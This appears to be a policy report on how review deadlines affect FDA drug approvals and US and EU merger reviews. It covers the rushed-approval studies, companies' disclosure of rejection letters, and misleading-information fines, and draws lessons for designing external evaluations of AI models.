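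Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If the near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the rest, about four of them would have had safety problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine extra drugs. With so few cases, a few disputed warnings greatly affect the result. The corrections cut the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three.

In a 2012 paper, Carpenter and his co-authors tested this again with 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with all others, controlling for the disease, the number of earlier drugs for it, priority status, the company's record of approvals and the year. For the near-deadline drugs, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, and the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high. The FDA and manufacturers also issued significantly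 more safety alerts about them. Manufacturers were somewhat more likely to discontinue a dosage form, such as one strength of tablet, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Based on the standard errors, the true ratio for withdrawals could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32. There is probably an effect in these data, but its size is too uncertain to quote with confidence.

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contained several clear data errors and omitted obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). After correcting the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between the time limits and later safety problems.

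A later FDA study by Schick, Miller and colleagues, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), reached a similar conclusion. It examined which facts known at the time of review predicted a safety withdrawal or a new boxed warning. Drugs with priority review, or with a boxed warning from the start, were more likely to have one of these outcomes. How close the approval came to the goal date did not predict them, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Of just over 200 drugs in the sample, 11 left the market and 30 received new boxed warnings. That is too few to rule out a moderate effect of timing, and Carpenter's numbers are also too small to measure such an effect.

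Downing and colleagues, who were not part of this dispute, followed about 220 drugs for a median of 11.7 years, according to a BMJ blog's summary of their results. Safety events were more frequent among the 52 drugs approved within 60 days of their deadline. This gives Carpenter's finding some independent support, though many of the drugs are the same ones studied earlier, so their histories are not new evidence.

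### Rushing without a deadline

Even if a formal deadline makes reviewers hurry, removing it may not solve the problem. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected 3,312 US approvals from 1980 to 2016 and another 4,871 from the EU, several European countries, Japan, China and South Korea. No regulator they know of has to approve a set number of drugs by the end of the year. Yet December accounted for 15% of approvals in the US and 21% elsewhere, when an even spread would give about 8%.

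Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the US but not in other countries, and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the West. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a break. A push to meet an annual quota is a poor explanation for the US figures, because the FDA counts its output by fiscal year, which ends in September.

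Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The result was similar for US drugs approved at the end of a month, and weaker in the EU. December drugs also had more reports in years when reviewers had more work left to do. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports.

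These are counts of reports, and a popular drug will have more of them even if it is safe. Cohen and colleagues controlled for market size in the US and still found the difference. They also estimated that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They reached the low figure by multiplying 77 December approvals by 1,200 reports each, counting 20% of those reports as extra, and assuming that 7.6% of the extra reports are deaths. This treats every reported death as caused by the drug, which FDA reports cannot establish, so the estimate is much less reliable than the finding about timing.

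The finding about timing is useful for AI because an outside evaluator with no legal deadline still faces other time pressures, such as a launch date, a holiday or another model arriving the next week. An open-ended review may therefore still end in a rush, and the developer will find it harder to predict when.

### Are the near-deadline drugs different to begin with?

None of these researchers could randomly assign drugs to deadlines. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so still be under review when the deadline arrives, and they might have caused problems no matter when the FDA approved them.

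Long reviews alone don't seem to explain why drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems. If they did, drugs approved after the deadline should have had even more. But the 2007 paper found that drugs approved just before the deadline had substantially different safety records from those approved later and from those approved very early, and the later work found more problems in the near-deadline group. The 2012 study also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had reached the same point in their reviews before PDUFA existed, and its result held up.

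A weakness of the comparison with later approvals is that drugs approved after the deadline may be safer because of extra work by the company. At the deadline the FDA can reject a drug it has doubts about, and the company may come back months later with better data or a safer label. This would still be an argument for giving reviewers time, but the harm would come from stopping the research early, not from careless reading in the last weeks.

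Carpenter and his co-authors suspect that the problem arises in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA consults its advisory committees of outside experts and settles the wording of the label, including its warnings. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications and had to rush to finish labels. Carpenter and his colleagues studied drugs approved between 1986 and 2006 and found that those under a deadline were significantly less likely to have gone before an advisory committee. Drugs approved near their deadline also seemed less likely than other drugs to have gone before a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

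The committee evidence is consistent with rushed reviews. It is also weak evidence against the idea that near-deadline drugs were simply harder to review, since hard cases most need outside advice. But committee meetings take time, so a drug that gets one may miss its deadline and drop out of the near-deadline group. That would produce the same statistics even if skipping the meeting did no harm.

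Cohen and colleagues had a cleaner test of whether the drugs themselves differed. Decisions are due in December for priority applications that arrive in June and standard applications that arrive in February. If the timing of applications had brought riskier drugs to December, the drugs *due* that month should have had more adverse effects, but they did not. December drugs were also no more novel in their chemistry or biological target, and had not been under review for unusually long. These results rule out the simple explanations, but reviewers could still be leaving awkward cases until December in a way that none of these measures detects.

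If the formal deadlines caused the excess of dangerous drugs, that excess should have moved when the deadline for standard drugs changed from 12 months to 10, as the peak in approvals did. Checking this would be a sharper test, but the main analysis in the 2012 study pools the two periods, and there may be too few withdrawals to analyze them separately. The studies exclude drugs the FDA never approved, so they cannot show whether deadlines also led it to reject good drugs.

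There is strong evidence that deadlines affect when reviewers make their decisions. It is more likely than not that deadlines also make some decisions worse. The main reason to think so is that Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern with different data and a different kind of deadline. But the FDA's economists are right that the case based on formal deadlines alone is fragile.

### What faster review was worth

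The deadlines may have been worthwhile even if some rushed approvals did harm, because patients got every other drug sooner. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, examined both approval times and withdrawal rates and found no clear loss of safety. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that drug companies gained $11 billion to $13 billion and that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life. They reached this extreme upper limit by attributing every safety withdrawal since 1992 to PDUFA and assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Philipson was an adviser to the FDA during this work.

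Philipson and Sun (2007) summarized that research in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* They estimated that faster reviews were worth $18 billion to $31 billion to society as a whole, and that the loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit slightly exceeds the highest estimate of the cost.

This does not contradict Carpenter, because nine extra dangerous drugs among 314 would raise the overall rate of severe problems from about 5% to 8%, an increase that a comparison of withdrawals before and after 1992 could easily miss. Carpenter did not argue for abandoning deadlines. Cohen and colleagues argue that year-end surges are hard to justify even if regulators are generally too cautious. Laxer review could then leave the public better off, but there would be no good reason to limit it to December. They suggest capping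 the number of approvals in any month, or holding drugs approved in a busy period for a second look in January.

The benefits of review deadlines apply less to AI than the harms do. Much of the gain from a faster drug review goes to patients who have no other treatment. A new AI model usually replaces one that is nearly as good, so users lose less from a three-week delay, although it may cost the developer a great deal. The harm from a bad decision could also reach people who never chose to use the model. A reviewer of AI models would also have trouble learning whether its deadlines were causing harm. In Downing and colleagues' study, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and most AI models will be out of use long before then.

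### The reviewer's haste and the company's candor

All of these studies measure what the reviewer did, using data on when the FDA approved a drug and what happened to patients afterwards. The data don't show which trials a company chose not to run, or what it knew but didn't disclose.

A later withdrawal doesn't show whether a reviewer overlooked a warning sign or the company never disclosed it. An application can run to 100,000 pages, so a company could hide unfavorable results in it, though it has less to gain from doing so without deemed clearance. If companies did this and hurried reviewers missed the results, there would be an excess of dangerous drugs among those approved just before the deadline. Carpenter found such an excess and attributed it to the FDA.

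The only check on applicants' behavior is Cohen and colleagues' test of filing dates, which found no sign that companies timed their applications to get a hasty December review. That is mildly reassuring about timing, but measuring candor would require comparing what a company knew about its drug with what it told the FDA, and when.

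## What drug companies disclose while the clock runs

Outsiders rarely learn what a drug company knew about its product during a review, but they can sometimes compare what the FDA told the company in private with what the company then told the public. The gap is large, and interpreting it takes some knowledge of the FDA's rules on timing, which affect what a company gains or loses by disclosing.

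### Refusing an incomplete application

The FDA has 60 days after receiving an application to check whether it is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency can refuse to file it, and the full review never starts. Since 2012, the ten-month goal for reviewing standard applications for wholly new drugs has run from the end of this check. A company therefore can't start the clock with half an application and supply the rest later.

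*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined refusals from 2008 to 2017. The FDA refused to file 98 of 2,475 applications, or 4%. It gave 644 reasons in its letters, 84.5% of them scientific, such as missing evidence on safety or manufacturing quality. The rest concerned legal requirements or the organization of the file.

A company whose application is refused usually loses far more time than it could have saved by filing early. By July 2019 companies had resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, typically after about six months. A company can also insist on a full review despite the refusal, but the FDA approved none of the four applications whose sponsors tried this. The threat of refusal evidently doesn't stop every company from filing too soon, because in about a quarter of its refusal letters, the FDA mentioned advice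 it had given before submission that the company had not followed.

There is little sign that the FDA uses refusals to gain time, since it refuses few applications and has to decide whether to refuse one before anyone knows if the review will run late. But Chahal and colleagues worked for the FDA and relied on the reasons it gave for its refusals.

### Bad news in month eight

If a company files a major amendment during the review, such as a full report of a new trial or a large reanalysis of an old one, the FDA may move its goal date back by three months, but only once in each round of review. An amendment at any point in the review can trigger this extension, though before 2012 only one filed in the last three months before the goal date could.

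Suppose a company is in month eight of a ten-month review when several patients in an ongoing trial develop liver damage. Reporting the cases in full could delay the decision to month 13 and could also change it. Even without such news, the FDA might reject the drug. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, found that the FDA approved 151 of 302 new drugs on first submission and another 71 after resubmission.

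In an example with invented numbers, each day of delay costs the company $1 million, so the extension costs about $90 million. If the report also raises the chance of rejection by 20 percentage points, and a rejection delays approval by a year, that adds an expected $73 million, for a total of $163 million. If concealment would cost $2 billion if discovered, hiding the cases saves money on average only when the chance of discovery is below about 8%.

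The extension doesn't always discourage disclosure. If reviewers receive a long safety report two weeks before the goal date and can't extend it, they may well reject the drug. A company with serious findings should prefer a three-month delay to a rejection. When the findings would not have changed the decision, the extension only delays it, so the rule most strongly discourages companies from volunteering mild or ambiguous findings.

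The rule also depends on how much the FDA has to read, and only indirectly on how bad the results are. A one-page report of three deaths may not move the date, even though a large trial with excellent results can. Bad results are therefore less closely tied to delay than in the earlier example, where every disclosed danger added 30 days.

The law requires drug companies to disclose some safety information during testing and review. A trial's sponsor has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that it suspects the drug caused, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. Companies that apply for approval must also send the FDA a safety update four months after they file. Knowingly lying to the agency is a crime, and the FDA can withdraw an approval based on an untrue statement of material fact.

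These duties work better for events in individual patients than for analyses. The company in the example would have to report the liver cases quickly if it suspected the drug. But it could wait until a month after the goal date to run the statistical comparison that would show whether the drug caused the cases, and until then it could truthfully say that it had no result. How often companies do this is unknown.

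### What companies left out of their announcements

If the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the problems and often suggests how to fix them. Until 2025 the FDA normally kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients depended on the company's account.

Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and five colleagues checked those accounts against the agency's own copies of the rejection letters. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015) covers all 61 applications that received a first rejection letter from the FDA's drug center between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers divided each letter and any press release about it into separate statements, in seven subject areas. They counted a press release as matching a statement in the letter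 if it covered the same issue, so even a vague mention could count.

Gaffney (2015) reported in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* that companies had made public 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%, in the FDA's rejection letters. They more often disclosed the most expensive problem, the need for a new trial of safety or efficacy, which press releases mentioned for 19 of the 32 letters that called for one. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

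Chahal and colleagues made a similar comparison for refusals to file and found that companies disclosed even less. They also searched companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors.

| | Rejection letters, 2008–2013 | Refusals to file, 2008–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters studied | 61 | 103 |
| Letters that the company announced | 50 (82%) | 16 (16%) |
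| FDA's reasons that the company made public | 93 of 687 (14%) | 35 of 644 (5%) |
| Safety and efficacy reasons made public | 52 of 341 (15%) | 11 of 196 (6%) |

The percentages probably make companies look worse than they were. Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, objected that Lurie's team never showed how many of the 687 reasons were material, or how many of the companies had to report to the SEC. They also saw the paper as advocacy by an agency that had wanted to publish its letters for years. They have a point, because a company that admits it needs a new trial but omits a dozen queries about labeling has told investors the main thing. But that doesn't excuse leaving out the deaths. Lurie said the information in the press releases was typically accurate (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015), so the problem was mostly omission.

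Securities law seems to make some difference. Companies with shares traded in the US disclosed 14 of their 42 refusals to file, while private and foreign companies disclosed two of 61. The researchers had fewer filings to search for the second group, which may explain some of the gap. Small companies disclosed 11 of 51 refusals and large ones five of 51, probably because one refused application is major news for a company with few products. A large AI developer could similarly argue that one alarming test result is immaterial to its investors.

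By the time a company announced a rejection, that round of review was over, so the company had no reason to fear that candor would prolong it. It was more likely worried about its share price. Lurie's results therefore show how much companies leave out when they don't expect anyone to contradict them, but not how the length of a review affects disclosure.

### Publishing the rejection letters

In July 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters, starting with more than 200 about applications submitted from 2020 to 2024. All of the drugs had since been approved, and most of the letters were already public in the FDA's approval files (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*). The bigger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters promptly. In about two dozen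 cases, the public had not known that the application existed, according to Hogan Lovells' *(Update) FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*.

The FDA has published the letters inconsistently since then. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency to give applicants notice and a chance to respond before it released a letter, and the agency paused publication. It posted 14 more letters in July, days after confirming the pause to Fierce Biotech. In November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports that the FDA has asked Congress for explicit authority to publish the letters and plans a formal rule.

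Stock analysts think companies have become more open. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Ritu Baral of the investment bank TD Cowen recalled a company that kept saying it needed clarity about why the FDA had rejected its drug. When she obtained the rejection letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the FDA, she found that the agency had been clear all along. Baral has the impression that companies now give more detail, though she had not seen a formal quantitative study. Disc Medicine published its rejection letter in February 2026 alongside the news of the rejection.

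The mechanism is plausible. In *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), lawyers at Debevoise warned clients that plaintiffs in securities lawsuits may cite differences between a company's statements and the FDA's letter. But a few analysts' impressions and one company's decision are weak evidence. A researcher could repeat Lurie's coding on letters from before and after September 2025, and the pauses in publication in 2026 would make the comparison more informative. If companies withheld more whenever they thought publication had stopped, it would be hard to attribute any increase in disclosure to a general change in companies' habits.

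Publishing the FDA's letters could also make companies less candid with the agency. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that publishing letters about unapproved drugs is unlawful and may hinder discussion between companies and the FDA, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies and the FDA will write to each other differently once they know the FDA's letters will become public. Either change would be harder to detect than a fuller press release and would matter more for safety.

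### When the first product waits longest

Some companies face a long review because the reviewer has never seen a product like theirs. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared approval times for the first medical devices of their kind with those for later ones. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies about 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

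Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was. Pioneers waited longer because the procedure for evaluating their kind of device was unfamiliar, and approval times fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines. Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that they are less able to afford the wait.

With drugs, by contrast, early entrants have an advantage. In FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern attributes this to drugs being a fairly uniform category that regulators have handled for decades. AI models are probably more like devices in this respect, because a new capability may need a kind of test that nobody has agreed on.

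If so, the first developer to submit a model with a new dangerous capability would face a longer review while the reviewers learned how to assess it, and its rivals would benefit from what they learned. That developer could wait for someone else to go first, although the rewards for launching early make this less attractive in AI than in devices. It could also present the capability as a small extension of something the reviewers have already seen. This second possibility is only a guess, because Stern measured delay and market entry, not candor. Publishing the test method in advance would reduce the incentive to do either, without mandating shorter reviews.

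### Two-month reviews

In June 2025 the FDA announced a pilot voucher program that promised decisions within one to two months, instead of the usual ten to twelve, for drugs that served national priorities such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. By November 12, 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The program brought approval forward by eight months or more for several drugs.

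Actual review times are hard to establish. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that opposes the program and whose president is now Peter Lurie, calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced the voucher, with a range of three to 189 days (CSPI 2026). Two approvals in July 2026, listed on the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page, came 210 and 237 days after the vouchers and raise the average to 129. But these figures are counted from the voucher, and a company may have filed its application long before or long after receiving one. The drug approved in three days, for example, was presumably already well into its review.

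Some of the promised speed comes from moving work to before the clock starts. The program plans for about 60 days of presubmission, a filing check of 14 to 21 days, and then a review of 30 to 60 days. The whole process therefore takes about 104 to 141 days, and the advertised one to two months cover only the review. The FDA asks for manufacturing data and proposed labeling at least 60 days before the final part of the application, according to its fact sheet, *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*.

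A very short review changes when companies submit information, so the FDA may hear about some problems earlier. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies also submit more or less of what they know. This would be difficult to measure with 22 drugs that officials hand-picked, often without giving a reason.

A short deadline didn't guarantee approval. Disc Medicine's drug bitopertin received a voucher for a faster review in October 2025, and the FDA rejected the drug in February 2026. The agency's dermatology division reportedly had to work on nothing else and asked for more time. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

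Some companies found the quick review less predictable than the slow one. Sanofi reportedly asked to take its diabetes drug out of the program after a political appointee became involved in the review. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the program, which the health department denies. Nine drugs remain in it, and career scientists have taken back control of the review timelines. The drugs' makers had planned for a two-month review and now don't know how long it will take. The PDUFA goals have lasted since 1992 partly because Congress renews them and companies pay for them, while the vouchers depended heavily on one official. An AI agency that promised a two-week review would face the same doubts if the promise depended on its director's enthusiasm.

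### What the FDA holds that AI testers don't

The drug companies in Lurie's study withheld information from the public that the FDA already had. According to *Agreements and Discrepancies between FDA Reports and Journal Papers on Biologic Agents*, an application includes the raw trial data and individual case reports of deaths, serious side effects and patients who dropped out. The agency also checks how companies ran their trials. In *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney (2025) counted 2,836 routine inspections for drug applications between 2017 and 2023.

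Public registration makes it harder to hide a trial completely. *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017* (Kaplan, Koong and Irvin, 2023) used the FDA's website and the federal trial registry to identify 1,149 studies of the 46 new drugs approved that year. US law generally requires sponsors of covered trials to post results within a year of completion. Even so, companies and researchers leave much out of the journals. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting* recounts how Lisa Bero and colleagues compared FDA reviews of drugs approved in 2001 and 2002 with published articles. They found that a quarter of the trials available to FDA reviewers were unpublished, so doctors who relied on journals could not see them. Most of the unpublished trials were unfavorable.

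The FDA does not always see all the safety data on a drug. According to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*, the agency's published rejection letter to Lykos Therapeutics, which wanted to sell MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, seemed to focus on unreported safety events at two sites. But the agency could delay approval while it investigated.

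An AI tester usually has no register of planned evaluations to check and no right to the raw results, so it may never learn that the developer skipped a test or left out its results. A drug company, by contrast, can't sell its drug if it skips the main trial. If AI developers are as selective as the companies in Lurie's study, the equivalent of the 86% that those companies left out of their press releases could be missing from the reviewer's file too.

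Refusal to file would work poorly in voluntary AI testing, because a tester that rejects an incomplete submission just loses whatever access it had. It would be useful only if a rule made the developer wait.

The major-amendment rule is easier to copy, because a tester and a developer could write it into a contract. The rule adds three months to a ten-month review, or 30%. For a 20-business-day AI review, the same proportion would be six business days. The extension would be available only once, and only for findings that take substantial work to assess. In the earlier worked example, a developer would still test and disclose if a danger added fewer than 7.5 calendar days. Six business days is slightly longer than that, so the extension might need to be shorter.

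A contract could also let the reviewer publish its own findings, which would make it riskier for a developer to release a selective system card. The White House has done the opposite by instructing CAISI to stop issuing public reports. But Temkin's worry about chilling discussion is more serious in AI, because a US developer that dislikes publication can withhold its next model from the testers.

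## Merger review: official records of how companies behave under statutory clocks

Merger authorities can demand a company's internal emails, so their published decisions sometimes record both what a company knew and what it told the reviewer. The drug approval data lack that comparison. Merger authorities also work to statutory deadlines, which are designed quite differently in the US and the EU.

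### The American clock

Companies planning a large merger must notify both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR), then wait 30 days before closing the deal. The clock starts when the agencies receive the completed form, or an incomplete one with a statement of reasons for the gaps, according to the statute's text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 18a*.

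During those 30 days, one of the two agencies takes the case. It can end the wait early, let it run out, or send each company a "second request" for documents and data. As the FTC explains, a second request stops the companies from closing the deal until both have "substantially complied" and, typically, another 30 days have passed. The companies can then close unless the agency asks a federal court for an injunction and gets one.

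Only a few percent of filings lead to a second request. For those that do, the review can last much longer than the statutory deadlines suggest, because the second 30-day period doesn't begin until the companies have handed over what the agency asked for, which can take months. *Merger Investigations* points out that the agency also benefits from a slow response, because it uses the time to collect information from other firms and analyze the evidence.

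Companies can also give the agency more time voluntarily. A buyer whose first 30 days are about to expire can withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days without paying a second fee. This restarts the 30 days, which makes sense when the agency seems nearly satisfied and another month might avoid a second request. After a second request, the companies often sign a timing agreement, in which they promise to wait longer than the statute requires before closing. They sign because the agency may sue if it runs out of time. The FTC's model agreement, published in 2018, sets the wait at 60 to 90 days after the companies comply with the second request.

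The two statutory waits add up to about two months, but the median significant US investigation took 11.6 months in 2025, up from 9.1 in 2017, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*. Akin Gump's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports that second-request investigations whose outcome the agencies published averaged 9.9 months in the first half of 2026. The average had been above 12 months for most of 2025, which Akin Gump described in January as the longest in about 30 years.

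The first 30 days matter most to a company deciding how much to reveal. The wait ends within a month if the filing raises no concern, but may last most of a year if it does. Because the wait depends so heavily on what the agency finds, a company with an awkward internal document has an obvious reason to hope the agency doesn't see it.

Once an investigation is under way, evidence that a merger is harmless may not shorten it much. According to Mondaq's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement*, investigations that closed without any action in the third quarter of 2025 took an average of 14.6 months, longer than those that ended in enforcement. That quarter had few cases, and by the next quarter the average for investigations that ended without a press release had fallen to 7.9 months. Still, if companies that are cleared wait as long as those that face enforcement, a company already under investigation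 loses little time by being open.

### Asking for more at the outset

The FTC tried to make the first 30 days more useful by requiring more information in the filing. Under a new form that took effect on February 10, 2025, companies had to describe in writing where they competed with or supplied each other, and submit more internal documents. National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026) reports that, by the FTC's account, this more than tripled the time and expense of filing.

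The US Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups sued the FTC over its new merger filing form in the last days of the Biden administration. The case continued after the change of government because the FTC's new chair, Andrew Ferguson, defended the form as the product of a "bipartisan consensus", according to Davis Polk's *District Court Vacates FTC's New HSR Rules*. On February 12, 2026, Jeremy Kernodle, a federal judge in Texas, struck the form down because the FTC had not shown that its benefits would reasonably outweigh its "significant and widespread" costs, according to Mondaq's *New HSR Rule Struck Down and Vacated* (2026).

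The FTC appealed, arguing that Kernodle had wrongly required it to identify an actual harmful merger that the extra information would have prevented, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Federal District Court in Texas Invalidates New HSR Premerger Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that the appeals court put the ruling on hold, which kept the new form in force until further order. The two sides had until February 26 to file arguments on a longer stay. Skadden's *Federal District Court in Texas Tosses FTC's 2025 HSR Filing Rules* (2026) advised companies planning to file in March to consider preparing both versions of the form.

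If Kernodle did apply the standard the FTC described, few reviewers could meet it, because an agency probably never studied the mergers that escaped scrutiny for lack of information. But the business groups have a point, since most of the extra work falls on companies whose deals harm nobody. An AI agency that required developers to submit all their internal test results at the outset should expect the same argument, and would benefit from recording the problems it found only because of that requirement.

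Nobody seems to have measured whether the new form made companies more candid. Investigations got shorter in 2026, but Akin Gump attributes this to the end of a backlog left by the previous administration. The agencies have also become more willing to settle. They reached seven settlements and brought no new court challenges in the first half of the year, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026).

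### The European clock

The European Commission has 25 working days from a complete notification to approve a merger or open an in-depth investigation, or 35 if the companies offer concessions, such as selling part of the business. An in-depth investigation lasts up to another 90 working days. Late concessions and agreed extensions can lengthen it to 125, or about six months. If the Commission misses a deadline, the merger is deemed approved.

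In practice, companies wait much longer. Dechert found that in-depth cases concluded in early 2022 had taken an average of 18.8 months from the announcement of the deal. Some of the difference comes from tolling. The Commission opened its in-depth review of Hyundai Heavy Industries' purchase of a rival shipbuilder, Daewoo, in December 2019. It stopped the clock repeatedly before prohibiting the deal in January 2022. The pandemic accounts for part of that delay, but the case shows that a limit of 90 working days may be a poor guide to when a company will get an answer.

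Much of the remaining time passes before the statutory clock starts. Merck, a German chemicals company, agreed to buy the US laboratory supplier Sigma-Aldrich in September 2014 and sent the Commission a draft of its filing that November. According to the European Commission's *Case M.8181 Merck / Sigma-Aldrich (Art. 14(1) proc.)* (2021), officials then sent seven sets of questions, spoke to other firms in the market and visited a factory. Merck formally filed on April 21, 2015, after 146 days of this preliminary work. The Commission approved the merger 55 days later, so nearly three-quarters of the review took place before the formal filing.

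Companies put up with these talks because the Commission can reject an incomplete filing and a well-prepared case is more likely to end in the first phase. The FDA's voucher program similarly moved work into a presubmission period. A strict deadline can make the official part of a review short and predictable while the unofficial part has no time limit.

The early talks could make companies more or less candid. They give a company time to find the right answer and officials a chance to ask twice, but a false statement in a draft may carry less risk than one in the final filing. In 2019, the Commission fined General Electric only for a statement in the formal notification and treated the same statement in two earlier drafts as background.

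European reviews also take longer when officials find a problem. A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane* surveyed several jurisdictions and found that unconditional first-phase approvals took an average of 18 working days in 2025, while those with conditions took 66. A company that can persuade officials there is no problem saves about ten weeks and may avoid having to sell part of its business.

### Three fines for misleading information

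Between 2017 and 2021, the European Commission fined three companies for giving it incorrect or misleading information during a merger review. These were the first such fines under the merger law that took effect in 2004.

| Deal | What the Commission wasn't told | How it came out | Fine | Share of deal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and WhatsApp (2014) | Facebook could match users of the two services automatically | WhatsApp announced account linking in 2016 | €110 million | 0.6% |
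| Merck and Sigma-Aldrich (2015) | Sigma-Aldrich was developing a new bottle closure, iCap | A third party told the Commission in 2016 | €7.5 million | Under 0.1% |
| General Electric and LM Wind Power (2017) | General Electric was developing a 12-megawatt offshore turbine | A customer wrote to the Commission | €52 million | 3.5% |

These shares are approximate. Facebook announced a price of $19 billion for WhatsApp, according to Reuters' *EU Says Facebook Provided Misleading Information During Its WhatsApp Takeover* (2016), and was fined about $120 million, according to DW's *EU fines Facebook millions over 'misleading' WhatsApp takeover* (2017). Bloomberg's *GE Fined $58 Million as EU Cracks Down on Bad Merger Info* gives the price of LM Wind as €1.5 billion. Merck paid about $17 billion for Sigma-Aldrich.

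In 2014, Facebook told the European Commission, both in its merger notification and in reply to a question, that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp users' accounts automatically. The Commission later found that automatic matching was already technically possible at the time and that Facebook staff knew this, according to its *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017). The Commission's account doesn't mention time pressure. Facebook admitted the breach, which reduced the fine.

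The false answer didn't affect the decision, because officials had also analyzed the merger assuming that Facebook could match the accounts, and had still found no problem. An AI reviewer could similarly ask whether a model's safeguards would be good enough if the model had a dangerous capability that the developer said it lacked. The reviewer would then depend less on the developer's tests, though it would still need to know how well the safeguards work.

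**General Electric.** When General Electric sought to buy LM Wind, a maker of wind turbine blades, the European Commission examined whether it would withhold LM Wind's blades from rival turbine makers. The answer depended partly on which turbines General Electric planned to sell. In its filing of January 11, 2017, General Electric wrote that it had no offshore turbine in development more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. But it had begun writing to potential customers about its next offshore turbine three weeks earlier, according to the Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019).

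On January 20, one of those customers sent the Commission a letter saying it now saw General Electric as a bidder for its future projects. The customer was already in touch with officials about another wind turbine merger also under review. Earlier that day, General Electric's lawyers had told the Commission about a French government grant for a larger turbine but played down its importance. The Commission demanded internal documents and received more than 350. General Electric withdrew its filing on February 2 and refiled 11 days later with the turbine included. The Commission approved the deal without conditions on March 20, the last of its 25 working days.

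General Electric said that its errors were minor and inadvertent, and that officials could have asked more questions. The Commission found it negligent but didn't accuse it of lying. Haste is an unlikely explanation, because officials had been asking about new turbines since October and the same denial had appeared in a draft ten weeks before the formal filing. If the first filing had been accurate and the review had taken the same time, General Electric would have had its approval in mid-February, about a month earlier than it did.

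The Sigma-Aldrich case has the fullest record of what people inside the company were thinking. To win approval, Merck and Sigma-Aldrich offered to sell most of Sigma-Aldrich's European business in solvents and inorganic chemicals. Officials asked which research projects belonged to that business. Sigma-Aldrich left out iCap, a closure it had developed for products included in the sale. An employee wrote in an email a few weeks after the approval, "We always tried to keep R&D out and were successful."

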